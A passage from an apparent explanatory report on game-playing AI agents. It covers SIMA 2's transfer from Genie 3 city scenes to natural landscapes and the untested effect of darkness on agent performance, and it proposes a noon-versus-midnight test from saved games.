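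In a further Genie 3 experiment, which reported scores, SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes and then improved on most of its test tasks in natural landscapes. The setting, objects and destinations all changed, and Gemini again scored the attempts. This is some evidence that practice in one kind of generated world can help in another, but it does not show what carried over.

None of these tests isolates weather or time of day. NitroGen's training included random changes to brightness, contrast and colour, but Magne and colleagues did not measure whether those changes helped it play at night. The SIMA Team already starts its tests from saved games. In a game that lets testers set the time of day, running the same save at noon and at midnight, with the same instruction and time limit, would show how much darkness alone lowers the agent's performance.
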